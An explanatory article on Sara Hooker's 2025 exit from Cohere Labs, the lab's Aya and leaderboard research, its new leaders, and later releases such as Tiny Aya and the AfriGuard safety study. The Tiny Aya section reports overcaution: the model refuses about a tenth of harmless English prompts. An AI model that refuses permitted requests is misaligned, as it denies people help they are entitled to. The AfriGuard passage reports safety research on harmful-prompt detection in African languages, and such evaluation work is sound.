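# Sara Hooker's 2025 departure from Cohere Labs and the lab's new leadership

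## What was Cohere Labs, and what did Sara Hooker build there?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, led Cohere Labs, the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, from June 2022 until September 2025. Marzieh Fadaee, a scientist on Hooker's staff, took over the lab with oversight from Joelle Pineau, who had joined Cohere in August 2025 as its first Chief AI Officer. Hooker and a Cohere colleague, Sudip Roy, founded Adaption Labs, a San Francisco company that is trying to build AI systems that adapt and keep learning as people use them.

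Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. The company builds large language models, programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text, and sells them to businesses and governments. At the time of the handover it had 450 employees and had raised about $1.5 billion, most recently at a valuation of $6.8 billion, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. That made it one of Canada's most valuable private technology companies, but still a small competitor to OpenAI or Google. In April 2026, Budaly (2026) reported in *Canada's Cohere To Merge With German AI Rival Aleph Alpha* that Cohere planned to combine with Aleph Alpha.

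A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, subject to a licence. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. It usually takes thousands of examples and can cost millions of dollars, according to *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026). Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. Most of the industry has relied on scaling, and Hooker is one of the better-known critics of that approach.

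### The lab and its programs

The lab grew out of for.ai, a research group that Gomez, Zhang and a circle of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 so that beginners could work with experienced researchers. Cohere revived the idea in June 2022 with a lab called Cohere For AI, which it renamed Cohere Labs in April 2025.

Hooker came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research divisions. According to the launch announcement (Cohere For AI, 2022), she worked there on models that are interpretable, compact, fair and robust as well as accurate. She had also founded Delta Analytics, which finds volunteer data scientists for non-profits. She set the new lab a research agenda around efficiency, meaning good results from less computing power, and she also wanted to change who gets to do research. She told VentureBeat in 2022 that she would consider it a success if a talented engineer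 from a place with no access to the field joined one of the lab's programs.

The resulting lab had a paid research staff and a much larger open community of unpaid collaborators, which Cohere Labs counted at 4,500 members from 150 countries by March 2026. Hooker recruited outside the usual centres, and in March 2025 the senior researchers were working from Germany, Denmark, the United States, Brazil and Colombia (Fortune, 2025). Some community members later took jobs at Cohere. Irem Ergün, for instance, joined the community in the lab's first year and now works for the company, according to a Cohere post of December 2026. A Research Scholars program, which began in 2022 according to Cohere's *Exploring the Unknown, Together*, gave newcomers mentors from the staff and access to the lab's computing infrastructure. The lab also gave universities and civic groups grants of free access to Cohere's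 models.

### Legal status and funding

Cohere has paid for the lab from the start. What kind of body it was paying for is harder to establish.

At the launch, Hooker said the lab was a non-profit that relied on Cohere for money and resources but kept "a distinct separation" from it to protect the lab's independence. TechCrunch's *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022) predicted that researchers wary of corporate ties would doubt this, and pointed to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and later took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Hooker answered that it was "up to us to prove that Cohere For AI won't turn to venture".

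In a statement to the US Senate, Cohere's chief executive called the lab the company's non-profit research lab, and journalists at Fortune and BetaKit still used the term in 2025. Cohere's wording has since changed. In a July 2026 job notice, Cohere (2026) called the lab "the dedicated research arm of Cohere" and offered the company's ordinary employee benefits. On Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, Cohere Labs describes itself simply as Cohere's research lab.

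The best evidence for a separate legal entity is a page of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, part of the University of Edinburgh, which states that Cohere established "a registered non-profit". The passage gives no country or register for the non-profit and reads like the company's own description. A separate entity may well have existed legally, but the public descriptions do not prove it. In practice the lab looks like a department of Cohere. As early as 2022 it advertised its research posts on Cohere's recruitment page, and in 2025 Cohere put it under an executive who also directs product development.

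### Aya

The project that defined Hooker's tenure began with a shortage of training data. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on pairs of prompts and good answers, and few such pairs existed in languages other than English. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 73% of the popular datasets were primarily English. Machine-translating those datasets helps, but it introduces errors and keeps the originals' cultural assumptions.

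So the lab asked speakers of other languages to write the pairs themselves. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Anyone fluent in a language could sign up on a website, from a phone or a computer, without knowing anything about AI (Kahn's description of the volunteers as computer scientists is too narrow). Some wrote prompts and answers from scratch, with encouragement to draw on the history, literature and customs of their own region. Others corrected existing pairs, including about a million that the team had machine-translated as raw material. Volunteers also rated one another's work. A public scoreboard gave two points for a new pair and up to three for a correction. Halfway through the project, the team added a quality score based on ratings by other speakers of the same language, and answers then became noticeably longer.

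During the project, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. The dataset the lab published in February 2024 holds 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of these from scratch, and the rest are corrections. At the time, it was the largest dataset of its kind written by people rather than machines. Coverage was very uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. In 12 of the languages, five people or fewer did all the work. Zulu and Sindhi had one volunteer each, so one person's phrasing represents the whole language.

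The lab used this material, along with much other data, to fine-tune Google's 13-billion-parameter mT5 into an open-weight model that follows instructions in 101 languages, 51 of which have little digital text. Üstün and colleagues report that the Aya model beat two earlier open models, mT0 and BLOOMZ, on most tasks while covering about twice as many languages. BLOOMZ is the larger of the two, with 176 billion parameters in its biggest version. A variant of mT0 called mT0x is a closer comparison because it was also fine-tuned on 101 languages, so breadth of coverage cannot explain a difference in performance. Aya had a 75% win rate against mT0x in tests with human judges in seven languages.

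Kahn takes Aya as proof that careful work on data can make up for size. The result against BLOOMZ supports that, for the models of the day. It is less clear how much the volunteers contributed to that result, since they did not write most of what the model learned from. Their pairs made up 199,500 of the 203 million examples in the training mixture, or about one in a thousand, while 168 million came from an enlarged version of an older collection of academic datasets. These counts do not measure influence, because the team gave its sources different weights in training.

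All this is now out of date, since the two rivals dated from 2022 and the lab went on to release Aya Expanse in October 2024 and Aya Vision in March 2025. Aya Vision handles images as well as text, in 23 languages. The lab offered its Aya models free through WhatsApp because so many people in Africa already use it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the lab's most disputed work, appeared in April 2025. It examined Chatbot Arena, then the ranking that AI companies cared about most. Shivalika Singh, also first author of the Aya dataset paper, wrote the paper with Fadaee, Hooker and others at Cohere, and with researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

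Students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Arena in 2023, and it became a for-profit company, LMArena, shortly before the paper came out. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from match results. If two models have skills *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). The published scores put these skills on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the votes.

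Any score computed from a limited number of votes is an estimate, and some estimates come out high by luck. A company that enters one model gets one draw. A company that enters N variants in private and publishes only the best gets the highest of N draws, and on average the highest of several draws exceeds a single one:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁], for any N of 2 or more, provided the scores vary at all.

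The ranking then compares one company's lucky score with another company's ordinary score. The gap widens if the variants really differ, because the company also learns which ones Arena voters like.

Singh and colleagues collected a sample of the Arena's matches from January to March 2025 and worked out who owned the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release, Google had ten, and academic labs had none. To see how much entering several variants could help, the team entered two identical copies of Aya Vision's smaller version without telling the operators. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies between them. Two different candidates for the larger version scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less satisfactory because the reported gains conflict. The summary of findings gives about 100 points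 from ten variants, while the body of the text gives about 50 points from 20.

The researchers also objected to unequal access to data. Companies can train on the prompts that Arena users send to their models. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture with 70% of its examples from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

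The authors disclosed that Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, had an interest in the study's findings. They began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing Aya Expanse to users less often than proprietary models.

LMArena rejected most of the findings in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. (Singh and colleagues count four on the main leaderboard up to March, all for their experiments.) LMArena argued that gains on ArenaHard prove nothing about the Arena, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error,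 and that the 100-point simulation depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users vote.

The point about margins of error does not rebut the paper. Chance can give two identical models different scores, and a company exploits this when it publishes the higher one. LMArena's objection about size is stronger. Its 11 points, worth less than two percentage points of votes, measure only luck, whereas the paper's larger figures also include real differences between variants. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this objection directly and adds that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if Arena votes track quality in general. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who took no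 part in the study, had doubts about that. The Logic quoted him on a Claude model that he rated among the best in his own use but that ranked very low on the Arena.

Later votes also don't help much in the first days after a release, when a high rank makes news. LMArena says it used to publish a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The votes that picked the winner could therefore also make up its first public score. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the company's first replies did not address the cherry-picking at all.

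LMArena did change some rules. It promised that, after heavy private testing, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has also kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. The company, now called Arena, went further in April 2026 by requiring developers to confirm in writing that any model scored before its release will be identical to the public version (Arena, 2026). It did not adopt the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a ban on withdrawing scores. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results in private, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that uses "one provider" in place of Meta's name.

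## Why did Hooker leave, and who took over?

### August and September 2025

Hooker announced on 11 August 2025 that she would leave Cohere the next month, as Murad Hemmadi reported in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* (2025). On 14 August, Cohere announced that it had raised US$500 million and appointed Pineau. The company promoted Fadaee to head of the lab in September, and Hooker had left by the end of that month.

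Hooker decided to leave well before she announced it. In August, Hayden Field of The Verge wrote that Hooker said she had made the decision two months earlier, which would be about June. She stayed through September to oversee applications to the Research Scholars program, BetaKit reported, although Field had described her as having already left. When Fadaee's promotion became public, Hooker's LinkedIn profile still listed her as vice president of research and head of Cohere Labs. Roy also left Cohere in September. He and Hooker had both worked from its California office, according to *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs* (Hemmadi, 2025).

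Two Canadian venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led the August funding round. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, the software company Salesforce and the pension fund manager PSP Investments, all existing investors, also took part, according to Torys' *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million* (2025). Cohere had also raised $500 million in July 2024, at a valuation of $5.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cohere raises $500 million in new funding*. The August valuation of $6.8 billion was about 24% higher. OpenAI's reported valuation at the time was $300 billion.

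PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation to accelerate enterprise efficiency* reproduces the company's announcement. Cohere said it would use the money to speed up its work for businesses and governments on agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It also introduced Pineau, saying she would advance "research and product development", but did not mention Cohere Labs or Hooker.

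Several other executives changed posts that summer. François Chadwick, a former acting finance chief of Uber, became Cohere's first chief financial officer. According to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*, Phil Blunsom moved up from chief scientist to chief technology officer, replacing Saurabh Baji, who left. Martin Kon, who had joined from YouTube in early 2023 and overseen revenue and fundraising, stepped down as president but kept his board seat and became an adviser. A company spokesman said that this was Kon's own decision, but *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle* (Hemmadi, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that Cohere had discussed the possibility of his stepping down with investors. Cohere made so many changes around one funding round that the three days between Hooker's announcement and Pineau's appointment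 are little evidence of a connection.

### Hooker's reasons

The news reports give the timing of Hooker's decision but not her reasons. She most likely left to start a company. She and Roy left the same employer in the same month and launched Adaption Labs in early October, so they probably began planning it while still at Cohere. Hooker later told Kahn that continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning from new experience without being retrained from scratch, was "probably the most important problem that I've worked on". Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) presents her years at Google and Cohere as a "tour of duty" before she started her own company.

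Kahn reported that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI and David Silver left Google DeepMind within a few months of Hooker's departure, and that both started companies whose methods might also lead to continual learning. Senior researchers could evidently raise money for ideas outside the large labs' main line of work.

This evidence is circumstantial, and Hooker made her remark to Kahn in February 2026, while promoting the new company. She had just raised $50 million for it and would naturally describe the problem it was working on as the most important one. She may also have left for some other reason and decided to start a company afterwards.

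Pineau's arrival is another possible reason, because Cohere gave her authority over the lab that Hooker had led since its launch. The only evidence for a connection is the timing, which is ambiguous. If Hooker made her decision in June, that was about two months before Cohere named Pineau. But Pineau had left Meta at the end of May, so Cohere could already have been talking to her, and Hooker, as vice president of research, could have known. None of the reports describes such talks or any friction between the two. Hooker's decision could just as easily have prompted Cohere to look for a more senior head of research, but there is no evidence for that either.

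Hooker was known as a critic of scaling, but Cohere's leaders were saying similar things in public, which makes a disagreement over direction a less likely reason for her departure. Hemmadi, in *Cohere says the future of AI is smaller, not bigger*, reported that the company planned to customize smaller models for its clients and concentrate on efficiency. According to BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous*, co-founder Nick Frosst argued on a podcast that more computing power would not necessarily bring the field closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches and then surpasses human abilities.

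They may still have differed over method. Developers train nearly all current language models by gradient descent, which means repeatedly measuring a model's error, working out how each weight contributed to it and adjusting all the weights slightly. BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* quotes Roy as wanting systems that adapt "without the computational overhead of traditional gradient-based methods". Cohere had customers waiting for models built in the usual way. Two people who wanted to work on an alternative had good reason to found their own company, even if nobody at Cohere objected to the idea.

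Cohere gave the lab to a member of Hooker's staff and put it under an executive with a long record in open research. These appointments do not suggest that the company was turning against the kind of research Hooker had promoted.

### Joelle Pineau

Pineau's post was broader than Fadaee's, covering the rest of Cohere's research as well as the lab.

Pineau studied engineering at the University of Waterloo and earned a master's degree and a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*. She is a professor at McGill University in Montreal and a core member of Mila, the city's AI institute, and she kept both positions when she joined Cohere.

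The University of Ottawa credits her with pioneering algorithms for making sequences of decisions without full information. A robot in a hospital corridor faces this problem when its sensors are too noisy to show exactly where it is. It can assign a probability to each possible position, update those probabilities after every movement and sensor reading, and choose the action with the best expected outcome over the steps ahead. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and "partially observable" means that the robot cannot see the state directly. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the number of positions and steps grows, so good approximate algorithms matter. Markov processes are the foundation of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns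 from rewards for its actions, although the university's claim that they are at the core of all machine learning is too broad.

Pineau joined Meta in September 2017 to open a Montreal branch of its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) group. She later led all the FAIR labs, which helped develop Meta's first Llama language model. According to Fortune (2025), she announced in April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was then starting to recruit a separate team to pursue AGI, and the company soon committed hundreds of millions of dollars to hiring researchers from its rivals.

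She is also an influential advocate of open science and of reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat an experiment and get the same result. This is difficult in machine learning because training usually begins from random weights, so two runs of the same program can differ, and because a published result may depend on settings or data that the paper leaves out. *The Leaderboard Illusion* raised similar concerns when it objected to companies publishing only their best scores.

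Accounts of Pineau's duties at Cohere differ slightly. BetaKit reported that she would direct both research and product development, while Hemmadi wrote that she would lead research and advise on new products. In 2026, the University of Ottawa described her as leading efforts to make Cohere's software more traceable and secure for companies and public bodies. Pineau told Hemmadi that the researchers would use feedback from the first installations of North, Cohere's platform for building AI agents, to improve its models. North's early customers included the Royal Bank of Canada and the telecommunications company Bell. The basic research at Cohere Labs is therefore only part of her job.

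Pineau had other offers. She told Hemmadi that she chose Cohere because its business applications were "actually interesting", because it tried to develop AI responsibly, and because it was one of the few companies with the people and money to train large models. She also wanted to help build Canadian companies that matter internationally. Hemmadi noted that Cohere had less money and fewer people than some of its competitors. Pineau was not worried and replied that a research project needs a solid team more than "a collection of stars".

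She saw more room for growth in business uses than in the consumer products she had worked on at Meta, and she thought business uses also raised hard research problems. A bank, for example, wants a model that works well on its own documents and keeps them confidential. Cohere wants to learn from all its customers to improve the next model for everyone, but keeping each customer's data private limits what it can learn.

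Cohere's founders have said repeatedly that they are not trying to build AGI. Pineau supported that position but argued that researchers have to work out how to scale models, train them with reinforcement learning and make them work in many languages and with more than text, whether or not their company is pursuing superintelligence. On that view, declining to pursue AGI affects what Cohere sells more than what its scientists study. The argument is plausible for those general problems but less convincing as a guide to priorities, because a company that needs revenue from banks and governments will probably put some questions ahead of others.

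Pineau may also differ from Hooker on scaling. She listed it among the problems researchers must solve to advance the field, whereas Hooker told Kahn that the returns from larger models were diminishing. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can study how to scale models well and still expect smaller gains from scaling than before.

### Marzieh Fadaee

Before joining the lab, Fadaee researched translation and search. According to her website, she took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Sharif University and a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Tehran. She defended her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam in November 2020. Her papers from her doctoral years deal with idioms, words that are difficult for translation systems, and ways to create extra training data for languages that have little. The Aya project later addressed the same shortage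 with data written by volunteers.

In October 2019 she joined Zeta Alpha, a Dutch start-up working on better ways to find and organize knowledge, and became its research lead for language processing. There she helped develop InPars, which uses a large language model to generate training data for search systems. She also worked on mMARCO, a multilingual dataset for training systems to rank passages by how well they answer a query.

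She joined Hooker's team in January 2023 as a senior research scientist and became a staff research scientist two years later. She co-wrote both main Aya papers, and the one on the model won a best paper award in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. She also worked on multilingual evaluation at the lab. *Global MMLU* examined cultural and linguistic bias in multilingual testing, and *INCLUDE* tested models on regional knowledge.

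Her interest in model rankings also predates *The Leaderboard Illusion*. *Elo Uncovered*, which she and her co-authors released in November 2023, asked how robust Elo scores are as a way to compare language models. Elo is a rating system from chess that changes a player's score after every match:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability of winning, calculated from the two current scores, and K sets how far one match can move a score. Each match starts from the scores the previous one produced, so the order of the matches affects the final scores. If two models start at 1,000 and each beats the other once, with K set at 32, the model that won the second match finishes about three points ahead. This is harmless in chess, where players improve and recent form is informative, but a finished language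 model does not change between matches. The Bradley-Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses avoids this problem by fitting all the results at once.

Fadaee announced her promotion on LinkedIn and X. She called it "an honor and a responsibility", thanked Hooker for shaping the lab and said she looked forward to writing its "next chapter" with Pineau. She described the lab's purpose as open science, fundamental research and sharing knowledge widely, much as Hooker had. Hooker replied to congratulate her. BetaKit asked Cohere about its strategy for the lab but had not received an answer before publishing.

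Fadaee knew the lab well and had worked on its two best-known projects, so her promotion suggests that Cohere wanted continuity. She lived in Amsterdam at the time, while Pineau works from Cohere's Montreal office. Cohere had announced that office in July 2025, along with a new agreement to collaborate with Mila.

Pineau was still Chief AI Officer in 2026, when the University of Ottawa awarded her an honorary doctorate. It is harder to confirm that Fadaee still headed the lab late that year.

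## What has Cohere Labs done under its new leaders?

Cohere Labs still works mostly on languages other than English. Since Hooker left, the research list it shares with the rest of Cohere has also included papers on AI agents. The lab's name appears on several Cohere products, but that practice began before the handover.

### Tiny Aya

The lab's main release under Fadaee is Tiny Aya, a family of five open-weight models that Cohere announced on 17 February 2026. Each has 3.35 billion parameters, about a quarter of the original Aya model's 13 billion, and the family covers 70 languages. It consists of a base model, a general version called Global, and three regional versions: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. At the launch, Cohere wrote that the future of multilingual AI "will not be one giant model", according to BetaKit's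 *From Amharic to Zulu*. Hooker seems to share that view, and she probably oversaw some of the work. The paper *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) lists her among its 26 authors, with a note that she is now at Adaption Labs.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually choose the pieces by running a program over sample text. If the sample contains little Khmer or Amharic, the program cuts those languages into many small pieces, which slows the model down and leaves less room for the user's text. The Tiny Aya team set each language's share of the sample with this formula:

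share of language i = (dᵢ × bᵢ) / Σₙ (dₙ × bₙ)

Here *d* is a weight based on how much data the language has, and *b* is a weight for its group, the languages that share its family and script. *b* keeps languages with little data from being almost left out. In most scripts, the resulting tokenizer needs fewer tokens than the tokenizers of three rival models, or nearly as few as the best of them.

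The original Aya project had asked volunteers to write prompts and answers for fine-tuning, but this time the team relied heavily on other AI models. The team translated existing datasets with either Cohere's Command A Translate or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whichever did better in each language, and had a model rewrite some prompts to sound natural and mention local things. For some of the data, three larger models each answered a prompt, and Cohere's Command A combined the best parts into one answer. Volunteers had written only a tiny part of the first Aya model's training data, so the change of method is smaller than it looks.

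To make the regional versions, the team fine-tuned one copy of the base model on data from every region and other copies on narrower mixtures. The narrower training improved the regional languages but could make a model less safe and less consistent at following instructions. The team corrected this by merging each regional model with the global one, which needs no further training because the models have the same structure. In the simplest kind of merging, every new weight is an average of two old ones:

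merged weight = (1 − α) × global weight + α × regional weight

The number α sets how close the result is to the regional model. The researchers also tried two more complex formulas and several mixing strengths. For each region, they kept the version with the best average, as long as no language did badly and safety did not get worse. The regional versions are most useful for translation from English. On a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation, they scored 5.5 points higher than Global in South Asian languages and 1.7 points higher in African ones.

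Salamanca and colleagues compared Global with similar-sized models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya.

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation, 55 languages | 46.0 | 41.9 | 40.1 |
| Mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
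| General knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |

Tiny Aya writes and translates well in languages that other small models handle badly, but it is weaker overall in general knowledge and mathematics. Its writing scores also vary less across languages than its rivals' do. However, the writing test covers the 66 languages the team trained Tiny Aya on, and some rivals were not designed to support all of them.

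The safety results need more caution. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, Global responded safely 91.1% of the time on average and 87.0% in its worst language, against 88.7% and 79.9% for Gemma. Command A judged the responses, but it had also written the combined answers used to train Tiny Aya to respond safely, which could easily favour Tiny Aya. In a separate English test, Global failed to refuse 15.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 44.0% for Gemma, but it also refused 10.4% of harmless ones, compared with Gemma's 3.6%.

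*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) disputes the lab's claim of balance. Compared with other models of up to nine billion parameters, Tiny Aya leaned strongly towards the languages with the most data and did poorly in those with little or moderate data. But the test included languages outside Tiny Aya's 70, such as Abkhaz and Apurinã, so the result may be due as much to languages the model never learned as to uneven performance in those it did.

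When compressed to about two gigabytes, with a small loss of quality, Tiny Aya produces 32 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and about ten on an iPhone 13. The licence in Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-global* forbids commercial use and adds the lab's rules on acceptable use.

The lab and its community have since built on the models. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* describes a version that reasons in English before it answers in any of 45 languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in the user's own language, increased the amount of text the base model can take in from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Cohere Labs Community's *Tiny Aya Vision* added image input by connecting an existing image model to Global and training only a small part of the combined system.

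### AfriGuard

Tiny Aya did much worse on safety in *AfriGuard*, a project the lab contributed to. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize a harmful request in ten African languages, name the type of harm and respond properly.

The researchers drew up ten categories of harm from existing safety policies and the work of experts on AI governance in Africa. They had Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in a country where people speak it. Other models had sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless prompts and two harmful ones, so that the topic alone would not show whether a prompt was harmful. Three native speakers judged whether the scenarios were realistic, and three labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Google's software translated the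 English text, and annotators corrected the translations. The dataset has about 2,000 prompts per language. Because all of them were first written in English, they may miss some of the ways people would phrase such requests in their own language.

The team scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model flags):

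F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Nearly half of the guardrail models, which companies use to filter prompts, scored 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model that other researchers had adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%. Naming the type of harm was harder, and scores stayed below 60%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the responses of ten models. Tiny Aya Global scored 79.6 out of 100 for safety in English but only 49.0 in the African languages, where Google's newer small model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored slightly lower, at 46.3. Tiny Aya's 30-point gap is hard to reconcile with the lab's own measurements, which found similar safety across languages. The model's training did not cover two of the African languages, Oromo and Twi, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Even if it had scored zero in both, its average in the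 other eight would be only about 61.

Many bad responses gave no dangerous help only because they were garbled or irrelevant, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". A test that counts unhelpful answers as refusals would rate the model as safe. Training on AfriGuard data raised Tiny Aya Earth's score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in the African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%.

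AfriGuard has 23 authors, of whom only Julia Kreutzer works at Cohere Labs. The two lead authors are at Saarland University in Germany, and many of the others belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. The lab also gave the team a grant to use its models. AfriGuard is therefore better evidence of the lab's outside connections than of what its own staff chose to study.

### Papers before and after the handover

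Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* list includes both the lab's work and papers by Cohere's other technical staff. As of November 2026, its six newest entries were dated from 12 September to 26 October. Judging by their titles or summaries, four of these were about multilingual AI, as were six of the nine papers that Cohere Labs featured on its website in June 2025, three months before the handover. The four recent ones were AfriGuard and papers on cultural riddles, understanding speech, and North Small Translate, a Cohere translation model.

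The share is two thirds in both groups, but the groups are small, and the lab picked the nine papers to represent its work, while the six are its latest. The papers show that multilingual research has continued, but they cannot establish a trend over two full years.

The other two recent papers, both from October, are about agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* is about using more computing power while a model works, by having several programming agents work together. *The Agentic Task Ecosystem*, listed under economics, records the supply of automation by agents. The website also has a research page on the future of work, next to the one for Aya. The lab has done related work before, as one of the nine papers from 2025 tested how well models collaborate with a programmer over many sessions.

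The lab's research is difficult to separate from the company's, even when papers list authors' affiliations. The Tiny Aya paper lists 12 authors from Cohere Labs and 14 from Cohere, including Pineau and the company's three founders.

Evaluation, Fadaee's other specialty, may have become less prominent. Two of the four research posts on Cohere's blog between January and September 2025 were about ways to test or rank models. None of the six posts from December 2025 to June 2026 was mainly about testing models. Their subjects included Tiny Aya, the open community, a visualization tool and a speech product.

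### Programs for outside researchers

The open science community is still active. In November 2026, Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community* page was inviting researchers, engineers and linguists to apply. In spring 2026, members wrote on the Cohere Labs Community blog about a multilingual benchmark for children's AI companions and about how fine-tuning affects a model's safety. Some members gain research experience through the community. Cohere described one from Nepal who had few opportunities at home, helped build two of the lab's benchmarks and co-authored the papers.

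The grants have continued too and may have become more generous. In June 2025 the lab offered subsidized access to Cohere's models, mainly for academic work that would lead to a peer-reviewed publication. By March 2026 it was offering free access, now called Catalyst Grants, to civic institutions and other organizations as well as academics. One recent grant went to Lemy, a non-profit tool in Toronto that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services for the people they help.

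It is less clear whether the Research Scholars program is still running. The menu on Cohere's website listed it in November 2026, but the menu on a page dated 4 December did not. The change may have another explanation, and Cohere is not known to have announced that the program has ended. Closing it would be a significant break with Hooker's plans, since she had delayed her departure to oversee its applications.

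### Cohere's strategy and the lab

Cohere spent much of 2026 promoting "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country or company controls itself. In September it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, the German company it had named as a partner in April. The agreement came too late to have had much influence on papers dated September and October.

The lab's research and the company's business overlap most in translation. On 10 September, Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) presented the new model as sovereign and open-weight. It covers more than 50 languages, and Cohere reported that its overall score on the WMT26 translation tests was higher than those of Google Translate and DeepL. It has 218 billion parameters, 65 times as many as Tiny Aya, but uses only 25 billion at a time. The model appears on the lab's list of papers. Its weights and those of North Mini Code,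 a product for software developers, are on the Cohere Labs page on Hugging Face. Research on agents is also commercially useful to Cohere, which sells a platform for building them.

But Cohere was already using the lab's name for commercial models when Hooker led it. In June 2025 the lab's website listed Command A first among "our models". Fadaee and Kreutzer also co-wrote *Command-A-Translate* with Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and others, about a translation model that Cohere released in August 2025, shortly before the handover. Sales also don't explain everything the lab does. Businesses have little demand for a phone-sized model that can write Wolof or Malagasy, and Tiny Aya's licence prohibits commercial use. The papers on agents suggest some movement towards Cohere's products, but there is little evidence of a larger change.

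On 27 May 2026, Mila (2026) and Cohere announced plans for joint research on how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, starting with French in Quebec. The subject suits the lab because Fadaee had studied cultural bias in tests for years, and it suits Cohere because the company wants Quebec's businesses and public bodies as customers. Mila and Cohere announced only that they intended to collaborate. Cohere made similar agreements with the universities of Toronto and Waterloo that summer, according to its *Company news*.

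In its December post, Cohere described itself as transparent and committed to open science, in contrast to "AI cartels". Madeline Smith, one of the lab's authors on Tiny Aya, said that Cohere releases its models openly so that researchers can study, adapt and build on them. That is largely true of the weights, but the licence terms vary. North Mini Code has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Cohere, so a business can use it freely. Cohere allows only non-commercial use of North Small Translate's weights, and the lab sets the same limit for Tiny Aya's. Salamanca and colleagues explain their methods in unusual detail, but they trained Tiny Aya partly on proprietary data. Other researchers can therefore study the finished model but cannot fully repeat its training.

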